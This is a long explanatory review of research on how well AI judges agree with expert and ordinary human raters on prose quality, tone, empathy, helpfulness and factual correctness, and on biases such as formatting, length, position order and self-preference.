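*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on how far editors agree about "slop", the popular word for generic, low-quality AI text. The researchers asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the term. The experts mentioned irrelevance most often, followed by factual errors and repetition. The researchers turned the answers into a list of faults, which three professional copy-editors used to assess news articles and short answers to search queries. Each editor first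 decided whether a text was slop overall and then marked the passages at fault.

The editors largely agreed on where the problems were. For each pair of editors, 64% to 80% of the passages one marked overlapped with passages the other marked. But they hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall, with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues attribute this partly to how rarely the editors called a text slop. That seems too generous, since they called 36% of articles slop on average, which is not a very lopsided split. AC1, the alternative measure of agreement, was also low, between 0.07 and 0.21. Agreement was somewhat better on news alone.

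This makes overall verdicts a poor target for an AI judge in at least some kinds of writing. Three editors may all mark the same sentence in a condolence note and still disagree about whether it ruins the note. A judge that points out weak passages can be measured against a clearer human standard, although the reasoning models that Shaib and colleagues tried could not reliably find slop either. Editors' more reliable agreement about weak passages may also help explain why LAMP was such useful training material, since edits record those judgments.

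### Training on critiques

People can also teach a judge by explaining their choices. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on 60,000 pairs of responses. Of these, 12,000 came with a written human critique and the rest with only a verdict. A helper model learned from the critiques to list the points that a good comparison should cover. The judge received a reward for choosing the right response and a further reward if its own critique covered those points correctly.

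On the writing-quality test, the method raised the score of a judge built on Gemma3-12B from 59.6% to 65.2%. Training on verdicts alone raised it to 61.9%, so more than half of the gain came from the additions that use critiques. The score of a smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, rose from 55.5% to 61.2%, though training on verdicts alone barely helped it.

These gains don't show that the judges moved closer to skilled writers' taste. The test used only the Chatbot Arena part of the Writing Quality Benchmark, where ordinary users give the verdicts, and the critiques covered general requests, code, science and multilingual text. Li and colleagues have shown that explanations teach a judge more than verdicts alone. Training a judge to have an editor's taste would presumably require explanations from editors.

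### Why trained and average taste differ

Skilled and ordinary readers may notice the same features in a text and value them differently. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) offers an account of how this can happen. Kitsch, in the paper's sense, appeals to emotions that almost everyone shares, handles them competently in a familiar style, and adds little to what the reader already felt. The longer condolence note, with its warm memories and its hope of a better place, fits this description. Many people would find it comforting, but an editor has probably read many others like it.

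The researchers took ten very short stories that had placed in a competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. In the main study, 101 online raters first chose the definition of kitsch they agreed with most, then compared the stories in each pair without knowing who had written them.

| Kitsch is writing that is... | Raters | Verdicts that the AI story was kitschier |
| --- | --- | --- |
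| sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
| very easy to read and take in | 17 | 70.6% |
| bad or tasteless | 22 | 31.8% |
| quirky or for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

The overall figure of 59.5% hides nearly all of this disagreement. In a pilot study where people used their own definitions, the overall figure was 50.7%. A researcher looking only at that number might have concluded that the raters saw no difference between the stories.

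Raters also preferred the AI story in 67% of votes, with no significant difference between the four groups. The link between kitsch and preference depended on how raters understood kitsch. Those who thought of it as easy reading preferred the AI story 80% of the time when they had found it kitschier, but only 52% of the time when they had found the human story kitschier. Those who thought of it as bad writing preferred the AI story 29% of the time when they had found it kitschier, and 91% of the time when they had found the human story kitschier.

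Klinge and colleagues argue that language models produce kitsch because learning to predict the next word favours conventional phrasing, and training on people's preferences then favours whatever pleases most readers. The study tested stories, not judges, but AI judges are usually language models with the same kind of training, so they may well have the same preferences. That would fit the LAMP results, where general judges tended to disagree with the trained writers.

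The evidence is limited to ten pairs of stories, all the AI stories came from one model, and the raters were not professional readers. The competition jury had picked the human stories as winners but never saw the AI versions, so nobody knows which it would have chosen. Still, a judge trained on votes for the more enjoyable story should learn to pick the AI version in most of these pairs, and its picks would match the average reader's preference. An editor looking for something less familiar would need to ask the judge a different question and check its answers against other editors' verdicts.

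## Can AI judges assess tone and helpfulness?

AI judges seem to assess tone better than they assess prose, at least when the developer asks about something specific, such as whether a reply encourages the other person to say more. In two studies, the judges came close to trained raters and agreed with them more than ordinary readers did. Helpfulness is harder to assess, because a judge that doesn't know the right answer may reward a wrong one for being well written.

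### Empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how experts, crowd workers and AI models judged the same 200 conversations, in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to be supportive. Three communication experts scored the conversations on 21 criteria from four sets of questions about empathy. Three AI models did the same, and their scores were similar to each other, so the main comparisons use only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

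The table gives weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts ratings that are close on the scale as partial agreement. The first column shows the median value for the three pairs of experts.

| Criterion | Two experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
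| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Staying relevant | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 criteria | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Gemini was a little worse than an expert and much better than the crowd workers. Its 0.60 is higher than an expert's 0.58, but Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini and the crowd workers with the median of the three experts' scores, which is easier to match than a single expert's scores. By the formula for pooled scores given earlier, a fourth expert compared with that median would reach roughly 0.68.

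Agreement was highest on behaviour that is easy to see in the text, such as asking questions and giving advice. Gemini did worst at judging whether a reply dismissed emotions, which is probably among the worst faults a supportive reply can have. The experts agreed with each other moderately well on this criterion, so it wasn't too vague to judge.

Crowd workers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 criteria. In one conversation, the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone has. Four crowd workers put the reply in four different categories, including validating emotions and demonstrating understanding.

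One of the datasets also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six criteria, their ratings agreed better with the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the support seekers and the crowd both rated generously, which would raise their kappa even if they liked different replies. They may be right, but a judge that copied these experts perfectly would still be poor at predicting how a bereaved colleague would rate a condolence note written for her.

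### Supportive replies that take the user's side

There is more reason to trust experts over recipients when a reply can be pleasant but bad for the reader. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges then scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user about what happened and who was to blame). Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend role increased endorsing and the therapist role reduced it.

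Two annotators from a counselling programme scored 60 of the replies, and 94 members of the public scored a larger set that included them.

| Weighted kappa | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two trained annotators | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Their average and Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Their average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Their average and the public's average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
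| The two AI judges | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

By the same formula, a third trained annotator would reach about 0.84 on soothing, 0.75 on reframing and 0.48 on endorsing. The AI judges scored lower on the first two and higher on the third. The endorsing result is uncertain, though, because the 95% interval for the annotators' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The AI judges also agreed with each other more than either agreed with the annotators, so they may share some tendencies that people lack, which would make a second AI judge a weaker check than a second person.

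The public did worse, missing by majority vote 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators had marked. They also rated the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, averaging between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to penalize endorsement little, if at all, whereas an AI judge asked directly about endorsement can often detect it. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and it is sometimes deserved.

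### Politeness and inflated marks

There is less evidence on politeness. The closest study is *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which compared GPT-4o with three human annotators. GPT-4o agreed with them most on empathy and respectful tone and less on ethical judgments, where the annotators also agreed less with one another. On empathy, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.65 with the annotators' average. The published reliability of that average implies that a fourth annotator's scores would have correlated with it at about 0.58, so GPT-4o did at least as well as another person would have.

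AI judges often score tone too high, even when they rank replies sensibly. For *Mind Companion* (2026), ten licensed therapists and psychiatrists and one psychology student rated ten pairs of replies. They gave GPT-5.2's replies an average of 5.30 for overall quality, while the AI judge gave them a nearly perfect 6.65. Both the human raters and the AI judge ranked GPT-5.2 above the original human therapist.

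In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, the AI judge gave one GPT model between 4.97 and 5 on all seven criteria, but crowd workers did not. In *StoryMI* (2026), experts and AI judges agreed about the psychological depth of therapy dialogues. However, the AI judges gave uniformly high marks for naturalness and for following the therapeutic technique, while the experts' marks varied more.

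### Emotions that people read differently

Readers often disagree about what a text expresses. One person may read a sarcastic comment as amused and another as annoyed. Ideally, an AI judge would be less certain about such a comment than about a plain thank-you.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) compared how much the emotion labels given by four models and by people varied for each of 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers asked each model for a label 40 times per comment. They measured the spread of the model and human labels with entropy, which is zero when every label is the same and rises as the labels vary more.

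The correlation between human and model entropy was 0.20 to 0.24. With so few people labeling each comment, human entropy is a noisy measure, so no model could have reached 1. But RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 0.47 after training on labels from the same collection, so the four models missed a good deal of the predictable variation in human entropy. They did better at naming emotions that people usually state in obvious words. The correlation between their labels and people's was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for approval.

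All four models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a developer should not assume that readers would agree just because a judge gives a consistent answer. Some mourners would take comfort from the line about a better place and others would resent it, and asking the judge 40 times may not reveal that disagreement.

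### Helpfulness is a weighted sum

Judging helpfulness means weighing several attributes together, chiefly whether the answer is correct, complete, clear and suited to the person who asked. Suppose the man who sent the condolence note now asks how he can support his colleague when she returns to work, and gets two accurate answers. Answer A gives three short suggestions that suit someone who barely knows her, while Answer B is a full guide with twelve suggestions.

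Two judges compare the answers and agree on every attribute. In the table, +1 means A is better on that attribute, −1 means B is better, and 0 means they are equal. The weights are invented.

| Attribute | Comparison | First judge's weight | Second judge's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Complete | −1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Clear | +1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Suited to the person | +1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
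| Weighted sum | | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| Chance of choosing A | | 38% | 77% |

The last row uses the logistic function, which turns a sum *s* into the probability 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). *JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026, fitted this kind of model to 21 AI judges. Each judge compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes.

On the 11,524 pairs where the judges were most divided, two judges agreed 49.8% of the time overall and 84.3% of the time on single attributes. We can learn almost nothing from the first number, because the researchers chose pairs on which at least a third of the judges had taken the minority side. If all 21 judges give a verdict, this limits the split to between 14–7 and 11–10, and agreement to between 53.3% and 47.6%.

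Across the full collection, the judges agreed 74.0% of the time overall and 88.2% on attributes. On the divided pairs, overall agreement was 24 points lower, but agreement on attributes was only four points lower. The judges mostly identified the same differences between the responses but weighted them differently. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 divided cases, with 57.6% agreement overall and 92.8% on attributes.

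Different weights can't explain all the disagreement, because the 84.3% is an average over attributes on which agreement varies a lot. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate and 66.0% about which had the correct final answer. So some of the disagreement is about facts, where at least one judge must be wrong. The rest looks more like a difference in taste. Even pairs of judges that had both compared at least 20 attributes consistently, and conflicted on none of them, chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

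A developer can also set the weights directly. The researchers kept each judge's attribute verdicts and learned new weights from the reference verdicts in each of 17 data sources. Average agreement with verdicts held back for testing rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. For three of the four judges tested, learning weights for six attributes worked better than listing the same six in a rubric. For the fourth, the two methods worked about equally well.

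### Fluent but wrong answers

At worst, an AI judge gives a wrong answer full marks for correctness because it reads well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three AI models sit the written examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models had to write a legal judgment. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the results. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

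| Model that wrote the judgment | Substance, out of 90: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language, out of 10: committee | Language: GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed all three texts, while the committee passed none. The largest gap was on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every text 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every text 28. Some of the articles the texts cited didn't exist. The committee members admitted that the texts had looked legally sound at first glance, but they then checked the reasoning.

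Karp and colleagues say that GPT-4o and the committee gave broadly similar marks for language. That is true of two of the texts, but GPT-4o gave all three an 8, including the one by Bielik, a small Polish model whose reasoning the committee found unintelligible. Three identical marks are poor evidence that GPT-4o could assess legal style, though the study gives much better evidence that it failed to assess legal substance.

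Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, examined when such failures happen. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with model answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked six models' responses as right or wrong. AI judges then saw one right and one wrong response to the same question and had to choose the right one. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

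| What GPT-4o had to compare the responses with | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o judged responses well only on questions it could answer itself. Writing out its own answer first made it judge even worse on the questions it got wrong, presumably because it then compared the responses with its own wrong answer. All five judges in the study did worse without an expert's answer on questions they couldn't solve. Current models can answer many more of these questions, so the problem probably now arises on harder ones, where people are also less likely to notice the errors.

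The expert's answer almost fixed the problem on the finance questions, but GPT-4o still overmarked the Polish judgments even when it had the correct analysis. The finance questions had unambiguous answers, often a figure that an AI judge could compare with the figure in the response. A reference answer helps less with marking a legal judgment, which requires following a long argument and checking whether each provision supports the point it is cited for.

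### Criteria written by physicians

Another approach is to split correctness into small, checkable claims. For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A response earns seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The AI grader only has to decide whether the response meets each criterion.

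Researchers usually measure agreement on these decisions with macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of criteria that both graders called met, divided by the total number of "met" verdicts they gave. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that this keeps the more common verdict from dominating. If a physician marks 90 of 100 criteria as met and another grader marks all 100 as met, they agree 90% of the time, but macro-F1 is only 0.47.

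Agnoli and colleagues repeated HealthBench's own check on 3,000 graded examples and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, found the reverse on 52 of the English conversations. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their grader with three physicians on 1,296 decisions about Chinese laboratory cases.

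| Macro-F1 | AI graders | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, English conversations | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.930 | 0.904 |

Zhao and colleagues' comparison is also fair in the sense discussed earlier. They compared the AI grader with the majority verdict of three physicians, and each physician with the other two plus a fourth who broke ties. Agreement was lowest on whether a response had applied the medical evidence correctly to the patient, at 0.848 for the grader and 0.801 for the physicians. All the responses came from one model, so the grader might do worse on other models' responses.

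In all three comparisons the graders were within about six points of the physicians, but overall agreement was far higher in Zhao and colleagues' study. The wording of the criteria may partly explain this. The physicians in that study broke each expected response into separate claims and tied every medical claim to a passage in a source. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that AI graders agreed with one another much more on criteria written for a single question than on generic ones shared between questions. However, a specific criterion catches an error only if somebody anticipated it.

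Scoring each criterion separately also shows what is wrong with an answer. Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness.

### Checking the facts first

Developers can delegate judgments of tone and clarity more safely if they first check the facts another way. They can remove or correct drafts with factual errors, then ask the judge to choose among those that remain. This prevents the judge from choosing a wrong answer because it is charming. The remaining disagreements are mostly about how much weight to give each quality, which the developer can set.

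The check can take less work than human judging. One verified answer can be used for every draft that responds to the same question, and a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues gave five AI judges either an expert's answer or a GPT-4o answer that people had confirmed was correct. Average kappa was 0.69 with the expert's answer, 0.61 with GPT-4o's and 0.46 with no answer provided. For the condolence note, someone only needs to ask the man whether he ever met his colleague's father.

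Emotional support is harder to divide up this way. If a user complains about her sister and the reply agrees that the sister was cruel, the reply's warmth comes partly from a claim about events that the judge knows only from the user, and no reference answer exists. The best a developer can do is ask the judge separately whether the reply takes sides. Chi and colleagues' judges agreed fairly well with the trained annotators on that question.

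## Which features sway AI judges more than they sway readers?

Formatting and AI authorship seem to sway AI judges much more than they sway readers. Padding sways only some judges, and the order in which a judge sees two texts matters mainly when they are close in quality. Researchers isolate most of these biases by making two versions of a text that differ in one respect. For example, they could present the same advice on supporting a bereaved colleague in plain paragraphs and under headings with bullet points. A judge that considers only the advice should rate both versions equally.

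### Formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran this test on five AI judges in spring 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of its answer to each of 50 questions, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple code chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could choose either version or call a tie.

Each score in the table is the share of verdicts favoring the formatted version minus the share favoring the plain one. A judge that scores +0.76 and never calls a tie picks the formatted version 88% of the time.

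| Judge | All topics | Factual questions | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

Soumik and a volunteer also compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With only two people, the difference between 57% and 73% could be due to chance, but the difference between 57% and 97% is too large for that. The two people agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce, so they had no shared sense of which version was easier to read.

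The gap between 57% and 97% may still exaggerate the difference in taste, because a judge that always picks the answer most readers prefer turns a slight preference into a unanimous one. But the practical effect is just as bad, since formatting would decide nearly every comparison between equally good answers, even though readers hardly care about it.

The bias was much weaker on creative writing, where GPT-4o even preferred plain text. Each of those scores rests on only ten questions, but the pattern makes sense because creative writing rarely uses bullet points. Judgments of helpfulness are more vulnerable to the bias than judgments of prose, because advice and explanations often come with headings and lists. Soumik acknowledges that some of the preference may be justified in those cases, because structure can make a technical answer easier to use.

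Asking the judge to analyse both answers step by step before choosing reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Soumik recommends either telling the judge to ignore formatting or converting both answers to the same format first. Conversion is more reliable because it removes the formatting difference, but the developer then has to check separately whether the layout suits the reader.

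### Length and position

Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported that AI judges favoured longer answers and were swayed by the order in which two answers appeared. Because of the order effect, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders. Both effects have changed since then, but they persist.

To isolate the effect of length, Soumik used 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. The padding added no new facts but raised the average length from 64 words to 178. In the table, a positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

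| Judge | Basic instructions | Step-by-step analysis first | Analysis, rubric and both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

On 50 pairs, chance alone can move a score by up to about 0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred padding, but the results don't establish that Claude preferred brevity. Step-by-step analysis, which reduced formatting bias, didn't reduce length bias and may have increased it. Perhaps a judge that has to list the merits of each answer finds more to list in the longer one.

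The judges also favored longer answers when the extra length was useful. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

To test for position bias, Soumik gave the judges two identical answers. No judge's score exceeded 0.04 in favour of either position, which suggests that position bias has almost disappeared. But this is an easy test, because a judge can detect that the answers are identical and return a tie.

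The judges did less well on 400 real pairs from MT-Bench. Soumik asked for each verdict again with the order reversed and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. This raised the share of ties from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so many of their verdicts had depended on the order. In their original verdicts, the judges picked the first answer in 53% to 55% of the cases where they chose a winner, compared with 52% for the human labels. Order therefore seems to cause more random noise than systematic error in these judges' verdicts.

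The noise gets worse when the texts are close, as it did for several of Chen and colleagues' judges on matched creative writing. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine small models on pairs of summaries and also found that order mattered more as the summaries became more alike. The smallest of these models tended to choose the first summary, and the larger ones the second.

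Judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts conflict removes any lean toward one position, but it takes twice as many judgments and can discard correct verdicts. Soumik tested this method on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Agreement with the labels fell for all five judges, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o, because every tie counted as a mistake. When ranking models, a developer can avoid most of this loss by counting a tie as half a win for each side.

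### Length-controlled scoring

Developers can also correct for length after the judging. Dubois and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares chatbots' answers. They estimated how much length affects the verdicts, then calculated how often a model would have won if its answers had been as long as its rival's.

A simplified version works as follows. Let *P* be the chance that the judge prefers model A's answer to model B's, and let *L* be the number of extra words in A's answer, in hundreds. The developer fits this equation to a large number of verdicts:

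log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bL*

Here *b* is the effect of length, and *a* is A's advantage when the answers are equally long. Suppose *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.5, and A usually writes 100 words more than B. The judge will then prefer A about 67% of the time. Setting *L* to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%, so most of A's apparent lead came from length.

This corrects the ranking of the models but not the individual verdicts. If a judge picked the two-paragraph condolence note because it is longer, the user still gets that note. The method can also overcorrect, because *b* includes any real merit that comes with length. If A's answers are longer because they cover points that B's leave out, the correction removes some of the credit A deserves.

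The alternative is to compare only texts of similar length, as Fein and colleagues did with Reddit stories. This makes fewer assumptions but leaves fewer pairs to judge.

### A judge's own writing

Self-preference is harder to isolate, because nobody can change who wrote a text without changing the text. Researchers usually hide the authors' names and check whether a judge still chooses its own texts more often than people do. They compare the judge with people because its texts may really be better. But a judge that picks whichever text most people prefer can choose its own more often than people do without favouring them, so it is fairer to compare it with unrelated AI judges on the same pairs.

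If the preference survives blind judging, the judge may be recognizing its own work. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can recognize their own writing and also favour it. But a judge might simply favour text that it finds easy to predict. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and researchers summarize how well it predicts a text with a measure called perplexity:

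perplexity = exp(−(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + log *p<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*)

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model assigned to the *i*-th word. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because it was written by choosing likely words. A common phrase such as "I am so sorry for your loss" would also have low perplexity, whoever wrote it.

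If AI judges favour their own texts because they recognize their own writing, a judge should still prefer its texts to equally predictable ones by others. If they favour them for being predictable, that preference should disappear, and a conventional note by a person should benefit too. The second possibility is probably worse for judgments of taste, because the judge would mark down unexpected phrasing from any writer, including phrasing an editor might admire.

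Soumik also tested for self-preference, using 50 pairs of answers by Gemini and Claude. The judges did not consistently favour answers from their own model family. But the two models had answered independently, so one answer in a pair could have been better than the other.

More capable judges don't seem to favor their own output any less. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that, in a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Soumik summarizes the same study more cautiously, as finding no strong link between capability and self-preference.

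A judge may also favour models that learned from its own output or from that of a closely related model. Tech Times mentions this bias, which is called "preference leakage". Developers often train new models on text from older ones, so a judge can be related in this way to another company's model. Choosing a judge from a different brand therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

### Human writing against AI writing

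Fang and colleagues found that AI judges favoured AI writing in general. Five models, told to write about 100 words, summarized 562 articles that already had human summaries of 95 to 105 words. Nine models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters then compared the human and AI summaries, seeing each pair in both orders. They rarely chose the human summary both times. They often favoured AI summaries written by other models, even a very small one, so the preference can't be explained by judges recognizing their own work.

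All but one of the judges preferred the AI summary more strongly the more its wording differed from the human one. Some increase is to be expected, since a judge can hardly show any preference between two nearly identical texts. Fang and colleagues also collected no human verdicts on the pairs, so readers might have agreed that many of the AI summaries were better.

For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare literature reviews on topics they knew. The reviews were written by people and nine AI systems, and the experts weren't told who or what had written each one. In comparisons between a human and an AI draft that had a clear winner, the experts preferred the human draft 77% of the time. The researchers then gave 500 comparisons to an AI judge, Qwen3-235B.

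The ratings below are for overall usefulness and use the Elo system from chess, in which a 220-point lead means winning about 78% of the time.

| Draft by | Experts' rating | Qwen's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
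| Qwen3-235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

Taken literally, Qwen's ratings imply odds of about 280,000 to 1 that GPT-5.2 would beat a human draft, but 500 comparisons are too few to establish odds that high. Ratings this extreme usually mean that one side won nearly every comparison.

Qwen ranked the AI systems almost exactly as the experts did when the human drafts were left out. It swapped only two neighbouring pairs, and both swaps moved a Qwen system up. That might reflect bias toward related models, but the experts had rated the systems in each pair less than 40 points apart, so it could easily be chance. Qwen ranked the human drafts eighth, whereas the experts ranked them first, and a developer who tested it only on AI drafts would have missed this disagreement and thought it an excellent judge.

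The human and AI drafts differed in many ways at once, so this result can't show which feature caused Qwen's misjudgment. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it was the fluency typical of AI models, which Qwen treated as quality. Other evidence also suggests this. When Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts preferred a human text to an AI one, GPT-4o rarely chose the human text, and the judge in the August 2026 creativity study gave full marks to every AI story. But on the same pairs that GPT-4o judged, o3 usually chose the text the experts preferred, so the bias varies a lot between judges.

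Stronger judges also did better on the literature reviews. The Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the experts' was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.47 for Qwen. But a judge that ranked all nine AI systems in the same order as the experts and put the human drafts sixth would score 0.82, so GPT-5.4 and Claude may still have badly underrated the human drafts.

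The newest models still do worse work than skilled people, and the same weaknesses could affect the models' judging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a clean one. If a model doesn't notice clutter when it makes a chart, it may not notice it when judging one either. It could then prefer its own work to a better human version, even without recognizing the work as its own, because the same taste would shape both the work and the judgment.

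### Which biases can developers correct?

Developers can correct for formatting by stripping out markdown, for order by showing each pair in both orders, and, to a large extent, for length by matching or adjusting for it. They can do this because they can measure each feature and hold it equal without rewriting the text. These corrections matter most when the judge's choices are used to train another model, since training can amplify a small bias.

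A preference for AI-like writing can't be corrected this way, because the style is part of what the judge is supposed to assess. Rewriting the human draft to sound like the AI draft would remove what readers valued. Subtracting a fixed amount from every AI text's score might help when the other draft is by a human, if the developer had enough human verdicts to estimate the amount. It would do nothing when both drafts come from AI models and the judge favours the more typical one.

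Adding another AI judge can reduce the effect of one model's preference for its own work, but probably not of a preference that the judges share. When judging the overall usefulness of the literature reviews, Qwen agreed with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, about 75% of the time and with the experts 61% of the time. The way ties were scored pulls the second figure toward 50%.

Showing the judge examples of expert verdicts worked better. Zhao and colleagues gave the judge past comparisons on similar topics or with a similar structure, along with research suggestions taken from human drafts. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking then matched the experts'.

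| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Randomly chosen examples raised Qwen's score to 0.63, about half of the full gain. Some of the rest may have come from learning what human drafts look like, since all the sample suggestions came from human drafts. A judge that had learned only to spot human writing would move closer to the experts' ranking on this test without getting better at choosing between two AI drafts.

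## Whose preferences are lost when the judge follows the average?

Suppose an AI judge chooses between two styles for a company's customer emails. Style A is chatty and full of idioms, while style B is plain. Of ten customers, seven prefer A, but only by one point each on a satisfaction scale. The other three learned English as adults and find the idioms difficult, so they prefer B by four points each. A wins the vote 7 to 3, although B gives more satisfaction in total, because the three customers gain 12 points from it and the other seven lose only 7.

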